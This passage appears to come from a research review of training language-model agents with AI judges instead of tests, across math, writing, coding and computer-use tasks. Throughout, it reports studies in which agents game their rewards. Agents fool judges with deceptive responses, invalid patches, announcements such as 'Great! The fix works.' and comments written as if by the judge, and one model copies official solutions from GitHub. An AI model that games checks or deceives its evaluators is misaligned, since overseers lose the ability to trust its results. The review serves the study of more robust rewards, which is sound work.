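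Difficulty doesn't settle the question either. Training with Agnihotri and Kapoor's judge lost a larger share of the gain on hard problems, but those runs also had fewer steps and a different reward formula. Kenton and colleagues compared judges of different strength on the same problems, and the weaker judge did worse. But the two studies also used different agents, problems and training algorithms, so Kenton and colleagues' experiment can't show how much of the difference between the studies' results comes from the judge.

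Training length also affects the comparison. Kenton and colleagues trained past the point where accuracy peaked and reported the peak value. Agnihotri and Kapoor stopped after a fixed number of steps, and accuracy under their judge was highest at the final check. With longer training, their agent's accuracy might have peaked and then fallen, or it might never have fallen.

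## Does a stronger judge close the gap?

The judges in the last section ranged from weaker than the agent to about 15 times its size, but the experiments also differed in their problems and training methods. To measure the effect of a better judge, researchers have to change only the judge.

"Stronger" can mean that the judge is better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training starts, that it is more capable relative to the agent, or that it is harder to fool as the agent changes. A judge can improve in one of these ways without improving in the others. Suppose an agent gets half of its math problems right, and two judges each grade 90 percent of its answers correctly. Judge A makes mistakes at random, so right answers earn 0.9 on average and wrong ones 0.1, and the agent does best by solving the problem. Judge B's only mistake is to accept every wrong answer written in a particular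 style. These make up 10 percent of the agent's answers, and each earns the full reward of 1. If the style is easier to learn than the math, the agent will adopt it, and judge B will end up accepting almost all of its answers, including the wrong ones.

The two judges would score equally well on a test of the agent's original answers. Even a real improvement in accuracy may change nothing. With the invoice plans, a better forecast made no difference until it crossed the threshold between the plans.

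### Larger reward models delay the decline

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) provides the best-known early evidence. The researchers trained reward models to predict which of two responses people would prefer. Because human labels are expensive, they used a fixed reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labelers. They then trained a 1.2-billion-parameter agent on the scores of smaller reward models, which had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

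As training went on, the stand-in's rating of the agent rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the agent's outputs have moved from those of the original model, the improvement in the rating was approximately

R = d × (α − β ln d)

The value of α was nearly the same for every judge, but β was smaller for larger judges. Setting the derivative to zero gives a peak at d = e^(α/β − 1), where the height is βd. For example, if α is 1, reducing β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from 2.7 to 4.5 and raises its height from 1.36 to 1.79. A larger judge therefore allows more training and a better result. But the formula still predicts a decline after the peak for any β above zero, and the whole improvement disappears at about 2.7 times the peak distance.

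The agent's size mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter agent gained less than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its rating peaked at almost the same distance. Gao and colleagues compared only these two sizes. They also warned that the formula might fail for agents capable of deliberately manipulating a judge, which theirs were not.

More training data also makes a judge stronger, but the returns diminish quickly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the achievable improvement grows roughly as

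√(the smaller of ln M and K)

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the judge and K is the permitted KL divergence. If K is large enough not to matter, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the improvement by only about 41 percent. Doubling it would take a trillion.

The formula closely fitted experiments in which a 70-billion-parameter reference model labelled up to 300,000 comparisons for judges of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. But the researchers used those judges to select or reweight a fixed model's responses, not to train an agent by reinforcement learning. Their theory also assumes that comparing two responses reveals nothing about any other response, whereas a real judge can generalise.

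### Twelve pairings of agents and judges

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Haosen Wang tested whether exploitation depends on the judge itself or on the capability gap between judge and agent. The agents were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, trained on the GSM8K word problems. The smaller agent trained with seven judges and the larger with five. The judges had no answer key and never changed.

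The study measured each judge's initial ability by its AUC, which is the probability that the judge scores a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. A judge that guesses at random has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect judge has an AUC of 1.

No pairing of agent and judge raised average accuracy on 200 held-out problems by more than 3.7 percentage points at any check during training. As a control, the study trained both agents on the answer key with the same recipe. After 150 steps, the larger agent gained 5.4 points on 500 held-out problems, with a 95 percent interval from 1.3 to 9.6. The smaller agent gained 2.2 points, which could be chance. Because the smaller agent didn't clearly learn from the answer key either, only the larger agent's failure to learn from a judge is informative.

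The table shows the larger agent's results on the 200 problems. Its accuracy before training was 61 percent.

| Judge | AUC before training | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted in steps 101–150 | Accuracy at step 150 | Gap to the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 0.68 | 56% | 98% | 43% | 22 points |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 0.70 | 54% | 91% | 44% | 21 points |
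| Qwen3, 0.6B | 0.70 | 55% | 99% | 46.5% | 18.5 points |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 0.81 | 36% | 78% | 59% | 6 points |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 0.87 | 22% | 54% | 61% | 4 points |
| Answer key | – | – | – | 65% | – |

The gap shrank from 22 points to 4 as the judges improved, because training with better judges hurt the agent's performance less. But even with the best judge, the agent finished where it had started, with no measurable gain. The smaller agent showed a similar pattern. It started at 33 percent and finished at 9 percent with the lowest-AUC judge, 33 percent with the highest-AUC judge, and 32 percent with the answer key. Its worst result, 2 percent, came with a 1-billion-parameter OLMo judge whose AUC was only slightly above the lowest.

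Even the best judge got worse, at one point accepting a solution whose only mistake was to add 5, 8 and 28 and get 31. To compare judges that started from different levels, the study calculated the increase in wrong acceptances as a share of the largest possible increase. For the 7-billion-parameter judge in the table, this was (0.54 − 0.22) / (1 − 0.22), or 41 percent. Across the twelve pairings, judges with a higher AUC tended to have a smaller increase (rank correlation −0.69, 95 percent interval −0.94 to −0.14).

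Within each family of models, the larger judge was also harder to fool, but size did not reliably predict this across families. With the smaller agent, the increase was 37 percent for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, 67 percent for an 8-billion-parameter Llama judge and 85 percent for a 7-billion-parameter OLMo judge.

### The judge or the capability difference?

Two of the twelve pairings suggest that a judge's own ability matters more than its advantage over the agent. In one, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge was about six times the size of the smaller agent, which fooled it after roughly 26 steps. In the other, the 7-billion-parameter judge was only about five times the size of the larger agent, which took roughly 90 steps to fool it.

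The full set of twelve pairings can't confirm that. The study calculated the capability difference from the judge's AUC and the agent's accuracy. With only two agents, a judge with a higher AUC almost always had a larger capability advantage over its agent, so there are too few pairings to separate the effect of AUC from the effect of the advantage. Only one judge was smaller than its agent, and it solved almost as many problems (58.5 percent, compared with the agent's 61 percent). The results therefore provide little evidence about an agent that is clearly more capable than its judge, as in the experiment by Kenton and colleagues.

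The short training is another limitation. Most runs lasted 150 or 200 steps, with 64 attempts per step and at most 256 tokens per solution. The judges also had to answer without reasoning first. In the first 50 steps with the 3-billion-parameter judge, the larger agent's accuracy rose by 23 points when it sampled its answers at random, but by only 3.5 points when it always chose the most likely next token. It had mostly become more consistent at giving answers it already favoured, as it also did with the answer key.

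Both agents had so little to learn in this experiment that it measures the harm from a poor judge better than the benefit from a good one. The almost complete recovery with the large calibrated judge in the last section shows that a good judge can also help an agent learn, though that result came from a different agent on other problems.

### When a better judge hides the failure

In mathematics, researchers can check the agent's performance independently, against an answer key. For tasks without an answer key, they usually substitute a larger reference judge, which the agent may also learn to fool.

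Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, a study at Meta and Yale. Their reference judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, which rated responses to general requests on a scale from 0 to 9. They trained smaller Qwen3 models to imitate its ratings. Some gave a score immediately, while others first wrote out their reasoning, which they had learned to do by imitating the reference judge's reasoning. The researchers then used these judges to train three agents with 4 to 8 billion parameters for up to 1,200 steps.

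Every agent trained by a judge that scored immediately eventually exploited it. The training judge's ratings approached the maximum while the reference judge's ratings fell. With larger training judges, up to 14 billion parameters, the reference judge's ratings still fell, but later and from a higher peak, as in the earlier work by Gao and colleagues.

Agents trained by the judges that reasoned first received higher and higher ratings from the reference judge, improving fastest after about 700 to 1,000 steps. But when the researchers read 100 responses from one of the highest-rated agents, they found that it had learned a consistent way to deceive judges. Its responses failed to do what the user had asked, yet the reference judge rated them highly.

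Rewriting the reference judge's instructions to counter the deception did not work. The deceptive responses also fooled GPT-4.1, a different OpenAI model, on the public benchmark Arena-Hard. In creative writing, GPT-4.1 preferred them to responses from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90 percent of the time.

The stronger training judge therefore made the failure harder to detect. The reference judge's ratings fell when the agent fooled a weaker judge, which gave a warning. But once the training judge had learned to reason like the reference judge, the agent could fool both, and a developer relying on the reference judge would have concluded that the gap had closed.

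A training judge's agreement with the reference judge did not predict whether the agents it trained would gain or lose the reference judge's approval. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, an 8-billion-parameter judge that reasoned before scoring reached 89.3, and its agents gained approval. A 14-billion-parameter judge that scored immediately, using written marking criteria, reached 89.7, but its agents lost approval.

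How the judge learned to reason seemed to matter more. A 4-billion-parameter judge that imitated the reference judge's reasoning scored 85.9 for agreement, nearly the same as the 86.0 scored by an 8-billion-parameter judge that developed its own reasoning through reinforcement learning. But only the smaller judge produced agents that the reference judge rated highly. Imitation may have passed on both the reference judge's standards and its weaknesses.

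### A conflicting result from creative writing

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) found that judges that reasoned before giving a verdict usually trained worse agents than judges that answered immediately. The agents wrote stories, and a 32-billion-parameter reference judge, trained on Reddit votes, compared the stories. The training judges were Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. At every size, the judges that reasoned were better at predicting the reference judge's verdicts on a fixed set of stories. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the judges that answered immediately produced agents with a higher peak rating.

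More training could also make a judge more accurate but less useful for training agents. One version of a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge agreed with the reference judge on 79.2 percent of the fixed comparisons. After 50 more training steps, agreement rose to 82.3 percent, but the earlier version trained the better agent.

These results may be consistent with those of Liu and colleagues. The reference judge for the stories gave verdicts without reasoning, so the smaller judges had no reasoning to imitate. Those that reasoned developed their own reasoning through reinforcement learning, much like the judges that Liu and colleagues found easy to exploit. But other differences could also explain the conflict. The two groups of judges in the story experiment differed in how they were trained as well as in whether they reasoned, and the reference judge answered immediately, which may have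 favoured judges that did the same.

Increasing the size of the training judge usually helped, even when the judge was already larger than the agent. A 4-billion-parameter agent reached its highest rating with a 14-billion-parameter judge that answered immediately. But it is unclear whether higher ratings meant better stories. One highly rated agent began 94 percent of its stories with the same line. Raychev and colleagues also had another, much larger judge compare stories from two of the matched pairs of agents. It chose the story from the agent trained by a judge that answered immediately in only 42 of 80 cases, which is close to chance.

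### Why judge accuracy is a poor guide

A standard accuracy test also doesn't measure whether a judge can distinguish between several attempts at the same task. Group relative policy optimisation uses only the differences between those attempts' scores, so a judge can be accurate and still give the agent little to learn from.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, tested this with medical and scientific questions. Their judges checked each response against a list of criteria, using either true-or-false verdicts or ratings from 0 to 10. With a 20-billion-parameter judge, ratings made the judgements less accurate in all four settings tested, measured against a majority vote of three stronger models. Yet agents trained on those ratings scored higher in seven of eight comparisons, probably because ratings produced fewer ties. If six of eight responses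 receive the same reward, 15 of the 28 pairs are tied, and the rewards don't show which response in those pairs is better.

How researchers questioned a judge could matter as much as its size. The usual method asks the judge to explain itself before giving a true-or-false verdict. With that method, replacing a 3-billion-parameter judge with the 20-billion-parameter one raised a 1.5-billion-parameter agent's score on one science test from 30.2 to 33.4 percent. Keeping the small judge but asking for its verdict before the explanation raised the score to 34.6 percent. A separate 120-billion-parameter model graded these tests, so they have the same weakness as other evaluations that rely on a reference judge.

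Changing the training algorithm can also substitute for a stronger judge. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a half-billion-parameter agent trained on GSM8K with a modified algorithm and a 1.5-billion-parameter judge performed as well as one trained normally with a 4-billion-parameter judge.

A judge that is more accurate on ordinary answers can still be exploited more often, even when it is given the correct answer. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied judges that compare an agent's answer with a reference answer. One judge gave the correct verdict on 97.9 percent of the agent's ordinary answers, compared with 93.3 percent for the model it was made from. On hard problems, agents exploited the more accurate judge in all three training runs, but the earlier model in only one.

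The extra training had made the judge better with ordinary answers but worse with some that contained no solution. It accepted two such answers on more than 60 percent of problems, while its predecessor accepted them on 13 and 37 percent. An ordinary accuracy test would miss this because, before the agent's training, such answers appeared only 19 times in about 175,000 responses. To study them, the researchers first taught the agent to produce them occasionally.

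Lyu and colleagues found a better way to predict which weakness an agent would exploit first. For each kind of empty answer, they multiplied three numbers:

responses per training step × share of responses of that kind × share of those the judge accepts

Suppose an agent produces 256 responses per step. If one kind of response makes up 2 percent of them and fools the judge 60 percent of the time, it will earn about three rewards per step. A kind that makes up 0.5 percent and fools the judge 90 percent of the time will earn about one. The agent is therefore more likely to learn the first kind, even though the judge is more vulnerable to the second. In the main experiments, multiplying a weakness's frequency by the judge's error rate identified the first weakness exploited in all 12 runs where exploitation occurred. Using the error rate alone identified it in six. A judge's strength in practice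 therefore depends partly on which mistakes the agent is likely to discover.

Most of this evidence comes from judges with no more than 20 billion parameters, but Kenton and colleagues used more capable models. When the solver could reply to its critic, their weakened judge started out less reliable than the normal judge with a single critique, but its reliability declined at about the same rate. They suggest that a judge's rate of decline may matter more than its initial reliability, although a less reliable judge did slow the agent's learning.

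## How much is lost in coding and in long tasks done by agents?

A judge that only reads code saves people the work of writing tests and setting up a computer on which the program runs. In coding experiments, two purpose-built judges trained agents about as well as tests did, while two off-the-shelf judges lost 13 to 64 percent of the gain. Outcomes are harder to observe for agents that use websites or plan research, and the coding results don't show how much those agents would lose.

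### Writing short programs

Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CodeScaler*, directly compared rewards based on observed and predicted outcomes. They trained two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, on 24,000 programming problems with reliable tests. One copy of each model was rewarded when its program passed every test. Other copies were rewarded with the score a reward model gave the program without running it. The researchers tried a general-purpose reward model (SkyworkRM), one made for code (AceCodeRM) and their own (CodeScaler). The table gives average accuracy on four benchmarks, with eight attempts at each problem.

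| Reward | 8B agent | Share of the gain lost | 14B agent | Share of the gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 24.96% | – | 31.79% | – |
| Tests | 37.01% | – | 39.12% | – |
| SkyworkRM | 29.33% | 64% | 35.08% | 55% |
| AceCodeRM | 33.19% | 32% | 38.17% | 13% |
| CodeScaler | 38.56% | None | 43.35% | None |

The loss on hard problems is larger than the averages suggest. The 14-billion-parameter agent trained with AceCodeRM scored only 0.95 points lower on average than the agent trained on tests. It scored higher on MBPP, a collection of basic Python exercises (81.2 percent against 75.5 percent), but much lower on competition problems from Codeforces (13.4 percent against 20.8 percent). On Codeforces, AceCodeRM lost 60 percent of the gain with both agents.

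CodeScaler did better than the tests, but it was trained on test results. Zhu and colleagues first trained the 8-billion-parameter model on the same 24,000 problems with tests as the reward, and kept the programs it wrote along the way. They labelled a program good if it passed every test and bad if it failed any, then trained CodeScaler to score good programs above bad ones. Its standard for good programs therefore comes from results, as with the PRM in *Math-Shepherd*. Its training data also included the kinds of mistakes that this agent makes at different stages of training. AceCodeRM's training also used test results, but it counted a program as correct if it passed more than 80 percent of its tests. Zhu and colleagues found that this looser rule produced a worse reward model.

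They also guarded against one easy exploit. A reward model can give a high score to code that looks plausible but isn't valid Python, so they gave zero reward to any program that failed a syntax check. A valid program with a raw score of z received a reward of ln(1 + eᶻ), which is always positive.

Zhu and colleagues think CodeScaler worked better than tests as a reward because its scores are finer, so it can rank attempts that all fail. Rewarding the share of tests passed would also rank them, but *CodeLift* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that this share is a poor measure of quality. A program can pass most of its tests without doing the difficult part, because one function may have a single hard test and another a hundred trivial ones.

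A judge that has learned from tests can also score problems that have no tests. When Zhu and colleagues enlarged the training set to 44,000 problems and used only CodeScaler's scores, the smaller agent reached 39.6 percent. With SkyworkRM's scores, it peaked at 31.0 percent before training collapsed.

Another option is to have a model write the tests and run the program on them. In *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a 4-billion-parameter model wrote the tests used to reward a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 agent. The agent improved about as much as it did with correct tests. This reward depends partly on a prediction, because the test-writing model has to work out what a correct program would return, but the agent's program still has to run and return that result.

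### Repairing real software

Most professional programming involves changing existing software. SWE-bench Verified, the usual benchmark for this, contains 500 real problem reports, called issues, from 12 Python projects. The agent explores the project's files and submits a patch, which is a set of changes to the code. The patch succeeds if it passes tests for the reported problem and doesn't break anything that worked before.

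Running those tests requires a copy of the project and the software it depends on. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes training in which the model made 1,024 attempts per batch, 64 at each of 16 issues, and each attempt needed a working environment. Running that many environments is expensive, which gives developers a reason to use a judge even when tests exist.

In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 agent on test results, on a judge's score, and on both. The judge was another copy of the model, trained to answer "yes" or "no" to whether a run had resolved the issue. Its score was the probability of "yes" divided by the total probability of the two answers.

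On SWE-bench Verified, the agent resolved 51.8 percent of issues after training on tests alone and 54.8 percent after training on both tests and a judge's scores, a difference of 15 issues. When trained on the judge's scores alone, the agent improved faster at first but converged less well later, which the researchers attribute to errors in those scores.

| Reward | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal-Bench |
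|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | 20.0% | 33.3% | 18.5% | 30.0% |
| Judge | 20.4% | 33.0% | 18.8% | 31.3% |
| Tests and judge | 22.4% | 35.7% | 20.0% | 32.5% |
| Poorly calibrated judge | 12.0% | 21.0% | 10.0% | 15.0% |

The good judge and the tests led to almost identical results, with a competitiveness gap between −1.3 and 0.3 points. The poorly calibrated judge produced a much worse agent, with about half the success rate on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. The table has no scores from before training, so it doesn't show what share of the gain each reward recovered.

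This judge had far more evidence than a judge approving a plan in advance. It was trained on up to 100,000 runs labelled with their test results. It was also given the agent's whole run, including the output of commands and the results of any tests the agent ran itself. The small gap therefore shows that a well-trained judge can often infer whether finished work is correct, but it is weak evidence about feedback based only on foresight.

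The combined reward limits the damage a bad judgement can do. If the judge's score is s, a successful run earns 1 + s, a finished but unsuccessful run earns s, and an unfinished run earns s − 0.5. A success with a score of 0.3 earns 1.3, while a failure with a score of 0.9 earns 0.9. Since s is never more than 1, the judge can't make a failure worth more than a success, and its score mainly ranks runs that had the same result.

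*Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used the same principle without training a separate judge. The agent compares pairs of its own runs that had the same test result, and the run with better debugging earns a small bonus. This improved the results of Qwen3 agents with 14 and 32 billion parameters on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Live.

*SWE-World* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses no real tests in the reward. A judge predicts which tests a patch will pass, and a language model also simulates the output of the agent's commands. Reinforcement learning with this judge raised a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 agent from 52.0 to 55.0 percent on SWE-bench Verified, and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 agent from 25.6 to 30.0 percent.

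Although the judge could read the tests and the correct patch, its verdict matched the real result on only about 75 percent of runs. The agents still learned, but the competitiveness gap is unknown because the main comparison is with agents that other groups trained using different models and data. In another run, the judge gave its verdict without reasoning first. After about 20 training steps, the agent began submitting short, invalid patches that the judge marked as correct.

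Researchers can also reward a patch without running it or asking a judge. *SWE-RL* (2025) compared the text of each patch with the patch that the project's developers had accepted, and scored their similarity from 0 to 1. After 1,600 steps of this training, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 model resolved 34.8 percent of issues in SWE-bench Verified in a single attempt when told which files to change. A version that had learned from worked examples resolved 29.6 percent.

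A reward for similarity can discourage good solutions that the human developers didn't think of. If the developers fixed a bug by adding a check to one function, an agent that removed the cause of the bug in another file would get a low score, even if its patch passed every test. This resembles the loss of plan B, although here the agent is limited by what a person did rather than by what a judge can imagine. The *SWE-RL* comparison doesn't measure this loss, because neither model had trained on test results.

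### Choosing among finished patches

The best-known result from *SWE-RL*, 41.0 percent, includes the effect of a second method. The trained model wrote 500 patches for each issue, and the researchers used model-written tests to choose one. The 6.2 points above 34.8 percent therefore don't measure what the agent learned from its reward. Many results for coding judges likewise come from a judge choosing among patches after the agent has finished training.

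*R2E-Gym* (2025) compared reading with running on this easier job. A 32-billion-parameter agent resolved 34.4 percent of the issues in SWE-bench Verified with one attempt at each. The researchers then collected 26 attempts at each issue and chose one.

| Method of choosing | Issues resolved |
|---|---|
| Judge that reads the run | 42.8% |
| Model-written tests and the project's existing tests | 43.7% |
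| Both | 51.0% |
| Perfect choice | 64.4% |

The judge and the tests did about equally well but had different weaknesses, so combining them helped. For most issues, fewer than 20 percent of the model-written tests distinguished the best correct and incorrect patches, so many patches tied. The judge rarely produced ties, but it relied heavily on the agent's description of its own work. In one case, it accepted an incorrect patch after the agent had written "Great! The fix works." When the researchers showed the judge only the patch, its success rate fell from 42.8 to 37.6 percent.

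If the same judge supplied the reward in reinforcement learning, the agent could learn that announcing success raises its reward, much as the mathematics agent in the experiment by Kenton and colleagues learned to add comments written as if by the judge.

Shum and colleagues show that two judges can be about equally good at choosing patches but produce very different results as rewards. One judge raised the success rate by 4.7 points when it chose among finished attempts, and the other raised it by 4.5 points. When used as a reward, the first produced steady improvement and the second caused training to collapse. The first judge was better at separating successful runs from failures, with an AUC 0.095 higher, and its calibration error was about a third as large.

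For example, suppose a judge scores four patches at 0.95, 0.90, 0.20 and 0.10, and only the first and third are correct. The highest-scoring patch is correct, so the judge looks perfect as a selector. But the average score is about 0.54, so group relative policy optimisation would reinforce the incorrect patch that scored 0.90 and discourage the correct one that scored 0.20.

### Rewarding plans and individual actions

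Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Is Not Enough*, studied a set-up much like the agent in the invoice example. One model, the planner, writes a plan. A second model, which doesn't change during training, writes a program from it. The usual reward depends only on whether the program works. Han and colleagues added a judge that marks the plan against a rubric, a list of criteria such as whether its steps are coherent. But the judge's mark counts only to the extent that the plan helps:

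reward = 0.5 × result + 0.5 × (rubric score × uplift)

The uplift is the second model's success rate with the plan minus its success rate without one. Suppose a plan has a rubric score of 0.8 and raises the success rate from 50 to 75 percent. If the program works, the reward is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.6. If a plan with the same rubric score lowers the success rate from 50 to 25 percent, the reward for the same working program is 0.4.

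The researchers trained three planners for 600 steps and tested them on four coding benchmarks, averaging three runs.

| Planner | Before training | Result only | Result, rubric and uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 50.5% | 52.3% | 54.9% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 25.8% | 32.5% | 34.5% |
| Qwen3, 4B | 64.7% | 65.9% | 68.3% |

The additional reward added 2.0 to 2.6 points, but the gain may not have come from the judge. To measure uplift, the researchers had to run the second model several times with the plan and several times without it, so the planner received more information about outcomes as well as a judge's opinion. The experiment compares two rewards that both depend on running code, so it doesn't test whether a judge could replace the results. It does offer a way to correct a judge that favors plans that sound good but don't work.

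Agents that repair software take many actions before submitting a patch, and the final test result doesn't show which of them mattered. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests alternatives to some of these actions. It saves the state of the computer at a few points in a run, returns to each point, and has the agent take a different action and finish the run from there. If the original run passed the tests and the alternative failed, the original action receives an advantage of 1. If both passed, it receives zero. The agent scored 41.7 percent on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 36.7 percent for ordinary training on outcomes with the same hardware and training time.

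This is a direct but noisy estimate of the advantage that a step-scoring judge is meant to predict. The 5-point gain shows that rewards for individual actions can help a software agent. But those rewards all came from observed results, so the gain doesn't show that rewards based on forecasts would help too.

Other step rewards for code also depend on execution. According to *RM -RF* (2026), PRLCoder labels each line of a program by changing it and checking whether the altered program compiles and works. It trains a process reward model (PRM) on these labels, and the agent trained with this PRM significantly outperforms one trained on outcomes alone. *CodeMidas* (2026) describes another PRM, SWE-Shepherd, that scores a software agent's individual actions. Using such a PRM takes less compute than rerunning the task from many points, but its scores can become unreliable as the agent changes,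 as they did in mathematics.

### When the tests are wrong

All these comparisons treat passing the tests as success, but tests can accept incorrect patches. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, say that the tests do so for 28.5 percent of tasks in SWE-bench Verified, citing Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*. The figure comes from the first version of Rajan's paper, which counted 14 of 49 tasks. Rajan later found that the supposedly incorrect patches for three of those 14 tasks were the correct fix, so the corrected count is 11 of 49, or 22.4 percent.

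To find these faults, Rajan asked Claude Sonnet 4 to write patches that would pass the tests without solving the problem. One patch simply returned the text that the test expected. Rajan ran each passing patch on 6 to 12 inputs and compared its behaviour with that of the correct fix.

The result depends heavily on who is looking for faults and on what counts as one.

| Model writing the patches | Behaves differently on any input tried | Behaves differently on an input the issue describes |
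|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, without seeing part of the correct fix | 32.0% | 10.2% |

An agent in training wouldn't see the correct fix, so the last row is closest to its situation. The right-hand column is stricter, because a patch that differs from the official one on some unusual input may still be a valid solution. The 49 tasks come from only two of the benchmark's 12 projects.

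These percentages measure what the tests permit, and agents that aren't trying to cheat exploit the tests much less often. Rajan examined 873 runs from a public collection that developers had used to train a software agent. Every run had passed its tests. Another model reviewed the patches and judged 6.9 percent of them to be wrong. The figure was 5.4 percent in a second collection and 2.3 percent in a newer one.

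The share may be higher among leading agents. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote more tests for SWE-bench Verified and reran patches from the 30 highest-ranked agents. About one in five patches that had passed the original tests failed the new ones. The top agent's score fell from 78.8 to 62.2 percent.

Stricter tests can cause the opposite error, rejecting correct patches. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) notes that Yu and colleagues found 53 tasks whose new tests depended on details of the official patch, and had to revise or remove them. Rajan cites an OpenAI audit that found the same fault in at least 59.4 percent of 138 difficult tasks. An agent trained on such tests can lose good strategies even though its reward comes from observed results.

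An agent can also find the answer instead of working it out. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) describes a leading model that copied official solutions from GitHub on 351 tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of them. Developers often find such problems only after training has begun. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports 305 fixes to 114 sets of training tasks during a single training run. Some of these sets had revealed the names of hidden tests or included the solution.

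It is less clear how much imperfect tests harm the agent. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 250 MBPP exercises for 400 steps, and repeated this five times. One copy's reward came from the original tests, about three per exercise, and the other's came from about a hundred additional tests per exercise. The original tests inflated the reward by 8.4 percentage points, but the two copies finished only 0.2 points apart on new exercises, with a one-sided 95 percent upper bound of 0.75 points on the difference.

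The small model seems to have made the same mistakes before and after training. As training went on, it didn't produce more incorrect programs that passed the original tests. A more capable agent, or one with more training, might learn to look for weak tests, and Zhang makes no claim about larger models.

Flawed tests also make the competitiveness gap harder to interpret. If an agent trained on tests learns to write patches that pass typical tests without fully solving the problem, a benchmark with similar tests would count those patches as correct and make the agent trained with a judge look worse by comparison. A judge that learned from test results may pass on some of the same faults to the agent it trains, and the benchmark would then miss them in both agents. The 3-point advantage from adding a judge in Shum and colleagues' experiment is small compared with the 16.6 points that the top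 agent lost under stricter tests. Running both agents' patches on the stricter tests would show whether the advantage is real.

### Using websites and other software

*Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) surveys agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. The agents' tasks often take 50 to 200 steps and usually provide a single reward at the end. Pages load slowly, websites change, and some actions are irreversible. Software projects at least come with tests, and a developer can restore a saved copy and try a different action. That isn't possible on a live website after the agent has sent an email or placed an order.

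An agent also learns little from a single reward at the end of a task while it still rarely succeeds. At a success rate of 2 percent, a group of eight attempts would contain no success 85 percent of the time.

Suppose an agent has to book a restaurant table for four people on Friday. A programmatic check could look in the restaurant's database for a booking with the right date and number of people. This is reliable, but a developer has to write a check for every kind of task. The developer also needs access to the database, which a real restaurant is unlikely to give. A judge can examine screenshots from any website without special access. But the final page may show only "Booking confirmed", so the judge can't tell whether the agent chose the right day.

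Programmatic checks can be incomplete too. A check that looks only for the address of the confirmation page would accept a booking for the wrong day. Hu and colleagues caution that rewards based on such evidence may be incomplete or possible to game. They describe a trend towards combining kinds of reward, because the most reliable ones are hard to provide for large numbers of tasks.

A judge who looks at the final screen infers from partial evidence whether the booking has happened, rather than predicting whether it will. Comparing this judge with a database check would measure the loss from not seeing the whole outcome. Measuring the loss from relying on foresight would require the judge to score each click before seeing where it led.

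When success is rare, even an accurate judge can give most of its rewards to failed runs. A judge that accepts 90 percent of successful runs and 10 percent of failed ones will do this whenever fewer than 10 percent of runs succeed.

| Agent's success rate | Successful runs accepted | Failed runs accepted | Share of accepted runs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45% of all runs | 5% of all runs | 90% |
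| 5% | 4.5% of all runs | 9.5% of all runs | 32% |

The judge is right 90 percent of the time in both rows. The agent could still learn if the judge's mistakes were random. But if most of the accepted failures share a trick, such as a confident closing message, the agent will be rewarded for the trick about twice as often as for real success. The results of Lyu and colleagues suggest that the agent would then probably learn the trick first.

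Long runs are also harder to judge because there is more to read. In the software experiments by Shum and colleagues, a judge limited to 32,000 tokens could score only 12.5 percent of runs. Raising the limit to 128,000 tokens let it score nearly all of them. Screenshots from 200 steps would add many more tokens.

A controlled comparison would train two copies of an agent on the same computer tasks, one with programmatic checks and one with a fixed judge, then test both with checks neither had trained on. The computer-use experiment in *RLAnything* came close, but its judge kept improving during training, so the gap for a fixed judge is unknown. The small gap in software repair can't be used as an estimate, because the judge there had thousands of runs with known test results to learn from and could read the entire patch it was judging. A judge of web tasks may have few reliable labels and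 see only part of what the agent changed.

### Planning research

An experiment can take months and cost far more than a test run, which is a reason to reward an agent for the quality of a research plan without carrying it out. A judge could mark the plan against a rubric that asks, for example, whether the study has a control group and enough participants. The judge can answer these questions by reading the plan, but can't tell from it whether the treatment works.

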